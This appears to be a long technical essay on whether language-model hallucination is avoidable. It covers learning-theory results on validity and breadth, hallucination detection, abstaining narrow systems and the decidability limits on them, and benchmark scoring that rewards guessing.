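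The reason is easiest to see when examples arrive one by one. Suppose a learner achieved both. We could then go through the candidates in order and check whether each agrees with the learner's model on the first $t$ strings, counting the examples already seen as part of the model's output. Every candidate other than $K$ disagrees with the model somewhere, so as $t$ grows, the first candidate that still agrees would eventually always be $K$. We would then have identified the language, which is impossible for this list.

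This theorem rules out less than it may seem to, because consistency requires an error rate of exactly zero. Suppose a model uses Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm 999,999 times in a million, and otherwise picks a string from a distribution that gives every string some probability. It can produce every valid string, so it has full breadth. After some finite time, at most one output in a million is invalid. Few users would notice so low an error rate, but under the theorem the model still fails to be consistent.

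Charikar and Pabbaraju's result does not require that a program can determine what the model can produce. In what they call *exhaustive generation*, the model may produce finitely many invalid outputs if the examples stop, and the examples and its earlier outputs count towards its coverage. Even with these allowances, exhaustive generation is impossible for the integer example.

The adversary again starts with 0, 1, 2, .... Because the truth might be "from 0 upward", the learner must at some point have a model that would produce only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then shows −1 and larger numbers until the model would produce only finitely many numbers below −1, then shows −2, and so on. The truth turns out to be all integers, but at infinitely many moments the learner's model would miss all but finitely many of the numbers below some point, and the finitely many numbers already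 shown or produced cannot fill that gap.

A slight change to the list makes exhaustive generation possible. Let the candidates be all integers and, for each $i$, all integers except $i$. A learner still can't identify the true language, because it can never rule out that some number it hasn't seen is missing. But it can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. This covers every valid number and contains at most one error, whereas with the earlier list a wrong guess about the language could be wrong about infinitely many numbers. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that the general condition for exhaustive generation is that each candidate $L$ has a finite set of strings such that any smaller candidate within $L$ that also contains this set lacks only finitely many of $L$'s strings.

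### Covering a share of the language

Since complete coverage is often impossible, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei ask instead what share of the language a learner can cover. They put the strings of $K$ in a fixed order $k_1, k_2, k_3, \dots$ and let $O$ be the set of strings that the learner ever outputs. The lower density of its output is

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1,\dots,k_n\}|}{n},$$

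which is roughly the share of the first $n$ strings that it keeps covering as $n$ grows. A learner that outputs the multiples of 4 has density 1/4 if the truth is all positive whole numbers, and 1/2 if the truth is the even ones.

Their first algorithm guarantees a density of 1/8 for every list, according to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025). A later one guarantees 1/2, and no algorithm can do better. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) explains that the adversary can show half of the strings before the learner gets to them. The adversary could do this even if the list had only one candidate, so the missing half is not due to ignorance of the language.

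The integer example gives some idea of how breadth and validity can coexist here. A learner that never goes below the smallest example could miss every negative number, because the adversary can show −1, −2, −3 and so on in turn. Suppose instead that whenever a new smallest example appears, the learner also outputs the number just below it, so it outputs −2 after seeing −1 and −3 after seeing −2. If the truth is "from −7 upward", this rule produces at most one error, −8. If the truth is all integers, it produces no errors and keeps reaching new negative numbers.

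However, this learner depends on a stream of new examples, whereas a released language model does not change until its developers retrain it. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure the density of everything the learner could produce at a given moment if the examples stopped. For every list, some valid learner has a density that repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1. But for some lists, no valid learner can keep its density above any fixed positive level. In general, then, a learner cannot detect when its density is high, because if it could, it could keep the model it had at one such moment until the next, and its density would stay high.

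### Whether more errors allow more breadth

Ganju and colleagues found a case in which avoiding errors conflicts with producing the full range of valid output. They give each string a deadline, so that the $i$th string of the language counts only if the learner outputs it by step $D(i)$. This reflects the idea that simpler or more plausible strings should come earlier. For some lists, any learner that eventually stops erring then has density zero, however late the deadlines are.

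To see why, suppose we rank the integers so that the non-negative ones have ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the negative ones have the remaining ranks. Only 20 of the first million ranks belong to non-negative numbers. The adversary shows only non-negative numbers until the learner has stopped trying negative ones and the deadlines for the first million ranks have passed. If the learner tried only a few negative numbers before it stopped, it has missed nearly all of the first million integers in the ranking. The adversary then shows −1 and repeats the process with a larger number of ranks.

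A learner can avoid this by continuing to produce some risky output. If the share of errors only has to fall towards zero, a density of 1/2 is possible again, provided that the deadlines grow faster than linearly in $i$. With a deadline of $i^2$, the share of errors in the first $t$ steps must be at least on the order of $1/\sqrt t$, which is about 1,000 errors in the first million steps. With a deadline of $10i$, the same calculation gives a constant share of about a tenth, so the learner cannot reach a density of 1/2 if its share of errors has to fall to zero.

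*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies error rates without deadlines. If the languages in a collection can be put in a list, even an infinite one, a learner can reach the best possible density with finitely many errors, so a higher error rate would not improve density. The paper therefore considers collections too large for such a list, and proves that for every error rate above zero there is a collection that a learner can handle at that rate but no lower.

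A simplified version of one of their constructions shows where the errors come from. Strings are grouped into boxes of 20, each with exactly 5 invalid strings, which can be any 5 in the box. The learner may not repeat an output. The adversary can decide which strings are invalid as the game proceeds, so it makes the learner's first 5 outputs from each box invalid. It also shows the learner 10 of the 15 valid strings. The learner outputs the other 5, so half of its outputs are errors. As with the birthdays in the calibration bounds, the learner can't infer whether a string is valid from the other strings.

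In the most extreme case, the collection contains every infinite set of positive whole numbers. The adversary can then always show a number larger than any the learner has output, so the learner never produces a valid number.

These results do not show that allowing errors increases breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues give a collection where it does not, consisting of all sets of positive whole numbers that include the powers of 2. A learner can avoid errors completely by outputting only powers of 2, which have density zero among the whole numbers. If the learner also tries other numbers, its density is still zero, because the adversary can make all of those numbers invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether there are collections where a higher error rate increases density.

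### False or missing examples

So far the adversary has shown only valid strings, and eventually all of them. Mehrotra and colleagues also let it show invalid strings and leave out valid ones. They prove that valid generation remains possible for every list if the share of bad examples falls to zero, as it would with 1,000 bad examples in the first million and 10,000 in the first hundred million. If the share stays at some constant level, valid generation becomes impossible for some lists.

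If the adversary may show infinitely many invalid strings, however rarely, then for some lists no learner can guarantee a positive density. The positive results about breadth therefore depend much more on perfect data than the results about validity do. However, Mehrotra and colleagues find that a learner can still guarantee a positive density under sparse contamination if the examples arrive roughly in order from simple to hard. They compare this with curriculum learning, in which a model is shown easier material first.

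Omissions alone do less damage. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Yannan Bai, Debmalya Panigrahi and Ian Zhang had earlier proved that valid generation is still possible for every list of candidates when the adversary leaves out any number of valid strings, as long as infinitely many remain and it shows no invalid ones. The learner can cope with the gaps because the list limits which patterns are possible.

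### Whether a detector could catch the errors

If a model cannot avoid all invalid output, its developers might hope to filter out that output with a separate detector. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) represents the model by the set $G$ of strings it can produce, and defines it as hallucinating if any of these strings is outside $K$. The detector sees valid examples one by one and can check whether a given string is in $G$ or in any candidate for $K$. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its verdict on whether the model hallucinates is always correct.

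They prove that a detector can succeed for every model and every truth on a list if, and only if, the list is identifiable. If the list is identifiable, the detector can identify $K$ and test the model's strings against it. Conversely, they use a successful detector to identify $K$ by treating each candidate as a model's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of $K$, and the detector rules out every candidate that contains strings outside $K$, so the first candidate to pass both tests is $K$.

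In the integer example, the difficult case is a model that can produce every integer. This model hallucinates if the truth is the integers from −5 upward, but not if the truth is all integers. The adversary can wait until the detector reports a hallucination, then show a smaller number, and repeat this forever, so the detector is wrong infinitely often.

Labelled errors remove this obstacle. Suppose the detector eventually sees every possible string, each with a label that says whether it is valid. It can approve the model until it finds a string that the model can produce and that has the label "invalid". This works for any list. (The check as Karbasi and colleagues print it would also flag a model for being unable to produce some valid string, which their definition does not count as hallucination.)

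Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove that labels also make it possible to generate with both consistency and breadth for every list of candidates. A candidate that is too large conflicts with some labelled example, so learning by enumeration works again. They suggest that feedback in post-training might reduce hallucination in this way without narrowing the output.

In practice, people label only a tiny part of what a model could produce. A detector that has found no errors may not have reached them yet, and no finite number of labels can rule them out. A label is more useful when it also helps determine whether other strings are valid. In the integer example, learning that −6 is invalid shows that every lower integer is invalid too, while learning that one date is wrong for someone's birthday still leaves 364 possible dates.

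### Range of output and range of questions

The two kinds of breadth overlap when each valid string is a question followed by its only correct answer, such as "Capital of Australia: Canberra". A model that covers all the valid strings must then be able to answer every question in them. A learner that is free to choose its own output can keep to the questions it knows, but it loses that freedom when a user chooses the question. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to a setting with prompts, in which the adversary supplies the start of a string at each step and the learner must complete it validly.

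Narrowing the range of questions does not always remove the trade-off, because a single question can have many valid answers. The integer example has only one question, "Name a number in the set", but the trade-off remains because the set might be all integers or all integers from some starting point upward. Removing "all integers" from the list of possible sets would end the trade-off by narrowing the range of possible truths. Settling for ever larger positive numbers as answers would avoid it by narrowing the range of output.

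### Finite models and finite data

All these languages are infinite. If string length is limited, every language becomes finite and therefore identifiable, because a finite language can serve as its own tell-tale. The impossibility results no longer apply in that case.

But while the data are incomplete, the learner faces the same dilemma as in the infinite case. Suppose the valid numbers start somewhere between −1,000 and 0 and end at 1,000. If they start at −600, the learner can guess the set correctly once it has seen −600. Until then, it must either leave out some valid numbers or risk producing invalid ones.

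How much a learner leaves out by avoiding errors depends on how likely the missing strings are. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the chance that the next one is smaller than all $n$ before it is at most $1/(n+1)$, since each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the smallest. After 999 examples, a learner that never goes below the smallest number so far therefore makes no errors and leaves out, on average, at most 0.1% of what the source produces. For birthdays, avoiding errors means leaving out the entire missing mass.

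## The case that a narrow system can avoid hallucination

A system can avoid errors about birthdays by leaving out the ones it doesn't know, and designers can build this behaviour in from the start. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. The database holds the answers to a limited number of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and the calculator solves well-formed calculations such as "3+8". The system answers "I don't know" to everything else. Because this system never hallucinates, they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

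### Why the system makes no errors

The program first compares the user's text with the stored questions. If one matches exactly, the program prints its stored answer. Otherwise it checks whether the text is a calculation and, if so, works out the result. If neither step succeeds, it prints "I don't know". A false answer could come only from a false entry in the database or a fault in the program, and people can look for both before anyone uses the system.

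Even the calculator has to be designed carefully to avoid wrong answers. Many programs give 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 because they store decimals in binary with limited precision. $9^{9^9}$ is a well-formed calculation, but its result has about 370 million digits. The designers would have to use exact arithmetic and have the system output "I don't know" when a result would exceed some size.

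Each of the impossibility results relies on an assumption that this system does not meet:

| Result | Assumption | What the system does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | The model must answer every question and learns the truth only from examples | It abstains, and its designers supply the answers |
| Undecidable problems | The model must answer yes or no in every case | It abstains |
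| Calibration bounds | The model's output matches the frequencies in its source | It says "I don't know" where the source gives an answer |
| Das and Srivastava's bound | All unseen statements are equally likely to be true | Its only new statements are calculations, which follow a rule |
| Trade-off between validity and breadth | The model must infer from examples what is valid, and produce all of it | It has the valid answers already and gives one per question |

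This system is consistent with the calibration bounds because its miscalibration cancels the rest of the bound. The same is true of a model that says "I don't know" about every birthday missing from its data. If the source answers every question and the database and calculator cover 60% of them, the miscalibration is 40%.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training, because they should not hallucinate. The argument holds only if "I don't know" does not count as an error, so it does not work under the definition that Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli use.

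### Lists and rules

A system that answers from a finite list is only as reliable as the people who compiled the list, and its answers can become outdated. A list from 2020 would give Kazakhstan's capital as Nur-Sultan, but the city went back to the name Astana in 2022.

The guarantee also depends on exact matching. If the list contains "What is the capital of Australia?", a user who asks "Which city is Australia's capital?" gets "I don't know". Designers could add a language model to recognize different wordings, but it might match a question about Austria to the entry for Australia. The system would then answer "Canberra", which is wrong even though every entry in the list is correct.

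Kalai and colleagues define errors using only the prompt and the response, not what the user had in mind, so some misunderstandings don't count as errors. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones.

One short program can answer infinitely many questions if they all follow the same rule. For example, a program can work out the day of the week for any date in the Gregorian calendar. If the program is correct, all its answers are correct for questions to which the rule applies. It would give the wrong day for a letter written in London on 10 June 1700, because England used the Julian calendar until 1752.

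### Presburger arithmetic

In some domains a program can settle every question even though no simple formula gives the answers. Logicians call a theory decidable if a program can determine, for every statement in the theory's language, whether it is true. A standard example is Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition and order but not multiplication. One of them says that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up every amount from 8 cents upward:

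$$\forall n\,\bigl(n \ge 8 \rightarrow \exists a\,\exists b\;\; n = a+a+a+b+b+b+b+b\bigr)$$

Here $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is", and all the numbers are zero or more.

Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that this theory is decidable. *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014) explains that he did this by eliminating the quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". For example, the statement that every number is even or odd means that for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that $x = y+y$ or $x = y+y+1$. We can replace the part about $y$ with a condition on $x$ alone, namely that $x$ or $x-1$ is divisible by 2. Whether this holds depends only on the remainder when $x$ is divided by 2, so it is enough to test 0 and 1. The condition holds for both, so the statement is true.

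Imamura points out that his limit on the coverage of abstaining systems does not apply to decidable theories, for which some program can answer every question correctly without abstaining. He adds that this is true only in principle and does not establish whether a real language model will do so.

It also does not tell us whether anyone could afford to run the program. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case, a result that *Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* recounts. For statements of length $n$, the worst case takes at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps, where $c$ is some positive constant. If $c$ were 0.1, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second, about as many as the largest supercomputers, would need the following times:

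| Length of statement | Steps in the worst case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 symbols | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4 billionths of a second |
| 60 symbols | 1.8 × 10^19 | 18 seconds |
| 70 symbols | 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 trillion years |

Faster computers would hardly help. With a million times as much computing power, the same 18 seconds would be enough for only about four more symbols.

According to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), Rabin suggested in a 1974 paper on theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence that Presburger arithmetic is undecidable in practice, even for statements short enough for a person to read through.

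However, these are worst cases, and many useful statements are much easier. *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic* notes that most practical applications use only statements without quantifiers, which take far less time to decide. Designers can also set a time limit and have the system say "I don't know" when time runs out. The system still makes no errors, but the number of questions it answers depends on how hard they are.

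Deciding statements in a slightly wider domain can take far more computation. According to *The complexity of Presburger arithmetic with power or powers* (Benedikt, Chistikov and Mansutti, 2023), the theory remains decidable when statements may also use powers of 2, as in $2^x$, but no fixed tower of exponentials in the statement's length $n$, such as $2^{2^{2^n}}$, bounds the worst-case time. If statements may use multiplication of any two numbers, no program can decide them all.

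### Checkers that block invalid output

A system can also let a model guess freely and use a separate program to block the wrong guesses. Suppose a user asks for two numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes some work, but if the model proposes 83 and 97, a program can confirm the answer with one multiplication. If the model proposes 81 and 99, the program blocks the answer, so the model's error doesn't reach the user.

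In mathematics, a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. If the checker is sound, every proof it accepts establishes the formal statement, however the model found the proof.

Karbasi and colleagues found that no detector can catch all hallucinations after seeing only valid examples. This doesn't conflict with their finding, because their detector has to infer from the examples what is valid, whereas here a programmer has written down the rule.

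A checker guarantees only the property it tests. If the user wanted the prime factors of 1,001, a checker that only multiplies the factors would accept 11 × 91, even though 91 is not prime (it is 7 × 13). A checker also can't guarantee that the model will ever produce an answer that passes. In mathematics, the proof might be too long to write down. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) gives an upper limit on the length of proofs of true Presburger statements in one system of axioms, but the limit is triply exponential, so it doesn't ensure that a proof of manageable length exists.

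*The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (2026) points out that a database used as a checker can reject output that conflicts with its records, but not an invented fact that conflicts with none of them. For example, if a company's records show that an employee joined in 2021, the database can block a claim that she joined in 2019. But if the model invents an employee, there may be no record that contradicts the claim. To block this as well, the checker must reject everything the records do not support, which limits the system to what the database contains.

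### Whether the system answers the right question

Suppose a user asks whether 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make exactly 7 cents. They can't, but if a model translates the question into a formula that allows negative numbers of stamps, the decision procedure will return yes, because four 3-cent stamps minus one 5-cent stamp is 7 cents. The procedure has correctly decided a formula that doesn't match the question. A proof checker has the same limitation, since it can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement is what the user meant.

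Zhelun Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, proposes a design that addresses this problem for questions about a company's data. A language model may influence which question the system answers, but never the value it returns. Suppose a sales manager asks which shop sold the most of a product last week. The system then works as follows:

1. The model extracts the details of the question, such as the product, the city and the week, and asks for any that are missing.
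2. An ordinary program checks whether these details fit one of a limited set of question types that the system can answer. If not, it declines.
3. The system states the question in plain language and the manager confirms it.
4. An ordinary program turns the confirmed question into a database query by a fixed rule and runs it.
5. The model may word the reply, but it cannot change the result.

The same confirmed question always produces the same query, so the company can check how the system reached any answer. A common alternative is to have the model write the query itself. Wu notes that software can force such a query to be valid in form, but this doesn't ensure that the query answers the user's question.

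The confirmation step relies on the user to catch any remaining misreading, and she might approve it by mistake. If "last week" means the last full week in the company's fiscal calendar, for instance, a manager might not notice that the dates differ from the ones she had in mind. A model could also word the reply incorrectly, describing a fall in sales as a rise even if a program inserts the correct number.

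Wu led work on a system of this kind at Apple from 2021 to 2024, which shows that a company can build one. The paper excludes figures on accuracy and use, so readers cannot tell from it how often users got a correct answer.

### Is it still a language model?

A database with a calculator is a language model in the formal sense, because it assigns probabilities to responses, even though it always gives probability 1 to a single response. It therefore disproves the claim that every possible language model hallucinates. But people who ask whether hallucination is avoidable usually have a chatbot in mind, and this system can't summarise a letter or answer a question worded in a new way. The example alone doesn't show that a system with those abilities could avoid errors.

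Kalai and colleagues go further in OpenAI's summary of their paper. They reply that hallucination is not inevitable because language models can abstain when uncertain. A model could then keep its general abilities and learn when to use them. They add that abstaining does not require a very capable model. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to judge how confident it is.

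According to the summary, being calibrated also takes much less computation than being accurate. This is consistent with the claim that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training, because the two claims use "calibrated" in different senses. In the summary, it means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, while in the theorem it means that the model's output matches the frequencies in its training text. A model can be right on 90% of the answers in which it has 90% confidence, and still answer "I don't know" far more often than the people who wrote its training text did.

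Learned abstention has no proof comparable to the simple argument for the database. A model that answers only when it is at least 99% confident, and whose confidence is accurate, can still be wrong on up to 1% of its answers. It also needs memory to keep track of what it knows, and Guo and Li showed that a model with limited memory for arbitrary facts must accept some false statements as true. So the claim that a general model can learn to avoid hallucination completely is much less secure than the claim that a narrow system can.

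### Limits that are built in and limits that are learned

Wu calls the two approaches structural and statistical abstention. In structural abstention, the system declines questions it cannot represent, so it doesn't need to estimate its confidence. In statistical abstention, the system produces a possible answer and then estimates whether to trust it. This can cover many more questions, but some errors will get through.

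Training a model only on a narrow subject does not limit what it can output. A model trained on nothing but questions about capitals will still produce some output if a user asks about birthdays. Its designers could impose a limit by setting the probability of every response to zero, except for the names of the 193 capitals and "I don't know". The model could then never invent a city, but it could still say that the capital of Australia is Vienna. To guarantee correct answers, the designers must also restrict which answers the model can give to each question.

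A gate outside the model can combine the two approaches. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence and using a gate to block its output when a score exceeds a threshold. The model cannot override the gate, but the gate is only as reliable as the score, so a false answer with a low score will still reach the user.

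A narrow system can include learned components, but the guarantee that it won't hallucinate has to come from a part that isn't learned. The learned components can interpret questions, search for proofs or suggest answers, as long as a reliable program determines what the user sees.

### Why naming a topic in the prompt is not enough

Developers often begin a chatbot's prompt with an instruction such as "You are a chemistry assistant. Answer only questions about chemistry." This usually makes the intended responses more likely, but it doesn't make any response impossible. Xu and colleagues treat the prompt as part of the input, so their theorem applies with any prompt. They also argue that a prompt is unlikely to describe every ground truth completely.

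Their own experiments show that an instruction may achieve little. The prompt for every task included an instruction not to share false information if the model didn't know the answer. In one task, they gave the models examples of how certain strings were ordered, then asked about pairs that included strings missing from the examples. The models could pass this part by answering "unknown" every time, but none of the five did. They tended to answer inconsistently, for instance saying "unknown" when asked whether one string came before another, but "true" when asked about the reverse order. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. When Kalai and colleagues tested four more recent models in February 2026, most abstained more often as the stated reward for abstaining rose. But with the heavier penalties for errors, all four scored worse than a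 model that always abstained.

Even if a model perfectly obeyed an instruction to stay on one topic, it could still hallucinate. A chemistry assistant may be asked for the melting point of a compound that appears nowhere in its training data. The birthdays of the 300 people in one village are a very narrow topic, but a model that has never seen them can only guess. Addition includes infinitely many questions, but a calculator can answer any of them up to its size limit. A domain is safe when the model has a reliable way to obtain or check the answers, which naming a topic doesn't provide.

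If developers put the answers in the prompt, such as a list of capitals, the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. But nothing guarantees that its output will match the list unless another program checks it.

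## How much a model may decline to answer

A system that never errs, such as the database with a calculator, is useful only for the questions it answers. In a note of April 2026, Imamura proves that no such system can answer every question in rich enough areas of mathematics. Most people ask other kinds of questions, and for those, researchers have to measure how many useful answers a model gives up when it abstains.

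### A limit on coverage in mathematics

Imamura considers a computable system that receives yes-or-no questions and always eventually replies Yes, No or Abstain. The system is *sound* if its Yes and No answers are never wrong, and it *covers* a set of questions if it never abstains on them.

The questions are about a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic. Like Presburger arithmetic, Peano arithmetic is about whole numbers, but it also includes multiplication. A statement is provable if it follows from the theory's axioms, and refutable if its negation does. If the theory is consistent, no statement is both provable and refutable, and Gödel and his successors showed that some statements are neither.

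Suppose we want a system that replies Yes to every provable statement and No to every refutable one. It may reply to the undecided statements in any way, including by abstaining. This sounds feasible, because we have excused the system from exactly the statements that the theory can't settle. Imamura shows that it is impossible:

1. Suppose such a system exists, and let $S$ be the set of statements to which it replies Yes.
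2. $S$ contains every provable statement and no refutable one. Logicians call this a *separating set*.
3. A program can determine whether any statement is in $S$ by running the system and checking whether the reply is Yes. This works because the system always replies.
4. But no program can decide membership in a set that separates the provable statements from the refutable ones. So the system can't exist.

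Step 4 is a classical result, for which Imamura cites a 1958 paper by the logician Raymond Smullyan. It holds because we can write a sentence $G$ in the theory's own notation that amounts to "the system does not reply Yes to $G$". If the system replies Yes, the theory can prove that it did by retracing the computation. That refutes $G$, so the system should have replied No. If the system replies No or abstains, the theory can prove in the same way that the reply was not Yes. That proves $G$, so the system should have replied Yes.

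A sound system must therefore abstain on $G$, and anyone can then prove $G$ by running the system and recording that it abstained. Its designers could add $G$ to a table of exceptions, but the amended system would have a new sentence of the same kind. So a sound system must abstain on infinitely many statements that the theory settles, since a table could cover them all if there were only finitely many.

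Abstention thus turns the errors of the diagonal argument into missing answers. Like those errors, the missing answers may be infinite in number and still almost never come up in use, since few people will ever ask a system about a sentence like $G$. The theorem also allows broad coverage. A system that searches through all proofs of up to a million steps and then abstains is sound (assuming the theory is consistent), and raising the limit extends its coverage. But no computable rule can always set the limit high enough, because the system would then cover everything.

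### If the system may run forever

The result changes if the system doesn't have to reply. A program can go through all possible proofs one by one, stop with Yes if it finds a proof of the statement, and stop with No if it finds a proof of the negation. It answers every provable or refutable statement correctly and runs forever on undecided ones. The sentence $G$ for this program is undecided, so it no longer causes a contradiction.

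This is little help to a user, who can't tell whether an answer will come in another hour or never. A time limit would solve that problem but bring back the gaps in coverage.

Imamura also shows that letting a system run forever on some inputs is not enough for some harder questions. These involve pairs of sets that no program could separate even with an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Suppose a system that sometimes runs forever could answer correctly on both sets of such a pair. We could use the oracle to detect in advance when the system would never stop, and make it abstain instead. The modified system would always reply and would separate the two sets using the oracle, which is impossible.

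None of this explains why a chatbot guesses someone's birthday when it could have abstained.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame such guesses partly on how developers test their models. If a correct answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn none, abstaining never maximises a model's expected score, no matter how unsure the model is (their Observation 1).

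The proof relies on there being finitely many plausible answers, one of which must be correct, so at least one has some chance of being correct. Giving that answer earns more than zero points on average, while abstaining always earns zero. A model that guesses 1,000 people's birthdays without knowing anything about them will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, but it will still score higher than a model that declines all 1,000.

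Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing useful. However, this assumes that every question has a definite correct answer, and some tests include questions without one. One benchmark for social bias includes a question about which of two people probably planted a bomb. The text gives no indication, so the correct answer is "unknown".

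To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025:

| How graders decide | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option or exact answer | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | None |
| Answer equivalent to the reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Either of the above, depending on the question | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
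| Reply follows the instructions | IFEval | None |
| Code passes the tests | SWE-bench | None |
| Language model rates the reply from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

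The survey is good evidence that the best-known tests of 2025 rewarded guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models results from this. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. Users may also add to the pressure to guess. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

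### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The model should therefore answer only if it is more confident than the target. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the scores work out as follows:

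| Target $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2. The correct value is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the 2026 version gives. A model that is 60% sure should abstain with either penalty, but one that is 70% sure should answer if the penalty is 2 and abstain if it is 3.

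Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Exams that use or have used them include India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that a test should state the penalty to the model, which otherwise has to answer or decline without information about which will score better. They also add that developers should do this in the main benchmarks instead of creating separate ones for hallucination.

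Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

Both models were then told that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now declined almost no questions and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.2% right. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were correct, so declining those questions had lost it few correct answers.

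### What a consistency check costs

Abstaining can cost more than this. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The error rates in this table follow from the accuracy and net scores that the paper reports:

| Model | Correct without check | Correct with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
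|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed roughly two to four errors for each correct answer it removed. That is worthwhile if an error does at least as much harm as a correct answer does good, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. The check also left many errors in place, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

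When the instructions stated the scoring, the models did better with the check at every penalty, including zero. But the check was different at zero penalty, where the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The experiment therefore shows that stated penalties make a method like this look good in tests. It leaves open whether developers would respond by releasing more cautious models.

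*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* found a similar drawback in a much smaller test, with 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. An instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking reduced the error rate from 30% to zero for GPT-4o and from 38% to zero for GPT-4o-mini, but each model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered from the text provided. An external gate blocked none of those ten, but when two sources contradicted each other, it let through wrong answers 70% of the time, because the models picked one source and repeated its answer consistently.

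### How models choose between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internals of models to see what determines whether they answer or decline. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions, including some to which nobody knows the answer and some whose answer isn't in the text supplied with the question.

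Before a model wrote anything, its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer was compared with its score for the most likely token that would begin an abstention. The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

By this measure, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%. They also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions. The gap between the two scores still helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the lean towards answering was stronger for the answerable question about 81% of the time.

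Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that promote answering tend to act early in the computation. Those that promote abstaining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the lean towards answering. When the researchers moderately amplified this second group, the share of unanswerable questions that the models would answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they would decline rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

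A small classifier trained on the activity of the same components achieved a better trade-off. It declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, its overall accuracy of 81.4% implies that it would still answer about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. Models therefore lose some useful answers needlessly when they abstain, because they already contain information that could be used to tell the two kinds of question apart. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, such as a false date for a well-documented event.

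### Invented concepts

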